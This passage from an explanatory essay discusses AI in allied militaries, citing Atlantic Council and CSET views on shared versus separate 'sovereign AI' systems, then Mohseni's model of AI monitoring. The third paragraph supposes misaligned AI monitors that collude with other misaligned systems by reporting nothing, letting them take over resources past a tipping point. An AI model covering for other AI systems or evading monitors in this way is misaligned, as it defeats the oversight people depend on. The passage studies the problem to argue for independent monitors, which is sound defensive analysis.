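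Against an AI opponent, the same tools could become a weakness. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues in a report on AI in NATO's forces that AI systems have much the same vulnerabilities as older computer systems, but that a breach would do more damage once the alliance depended on them. An enemy that corrupted the data in a shared system could mislead every member at once. A coalition with 32 separate systems would be slower, but a single break-in would not compromise them all.

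Governments already have other reasons to want separate systems. CSET describes a political backlash in allied countries against contracts with American technology companies, and doubts about those companies' reliability that the US government's recent actions against Anthropic have made worse. Several governments now want "sovereign AI" that they control themselves. CSET mainly sees this as a complication for joint operations, but it could also be a safeguard against an AI opponent.

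Mohseni's model shows why variety might matter. Suppose aligned AI systems leave 25% of resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and whichever kind keeps more spreads faster. Monitors catch misaligned systems half the time and take everything they have. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, the misaligned ones among them report nothing. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below 50% of the population and take over if they start above it. If honest monitors catch only 30% of misaligned systems, the tipping point falls to about 17%.

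Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Allies that build their AI systems separately could do this by monitoring one another's systems, but each would have to give its partners access to its most sensitive software. They may be reluctant to do so, since the United States hid some of its aircraft from its allies during the Kosovo war.
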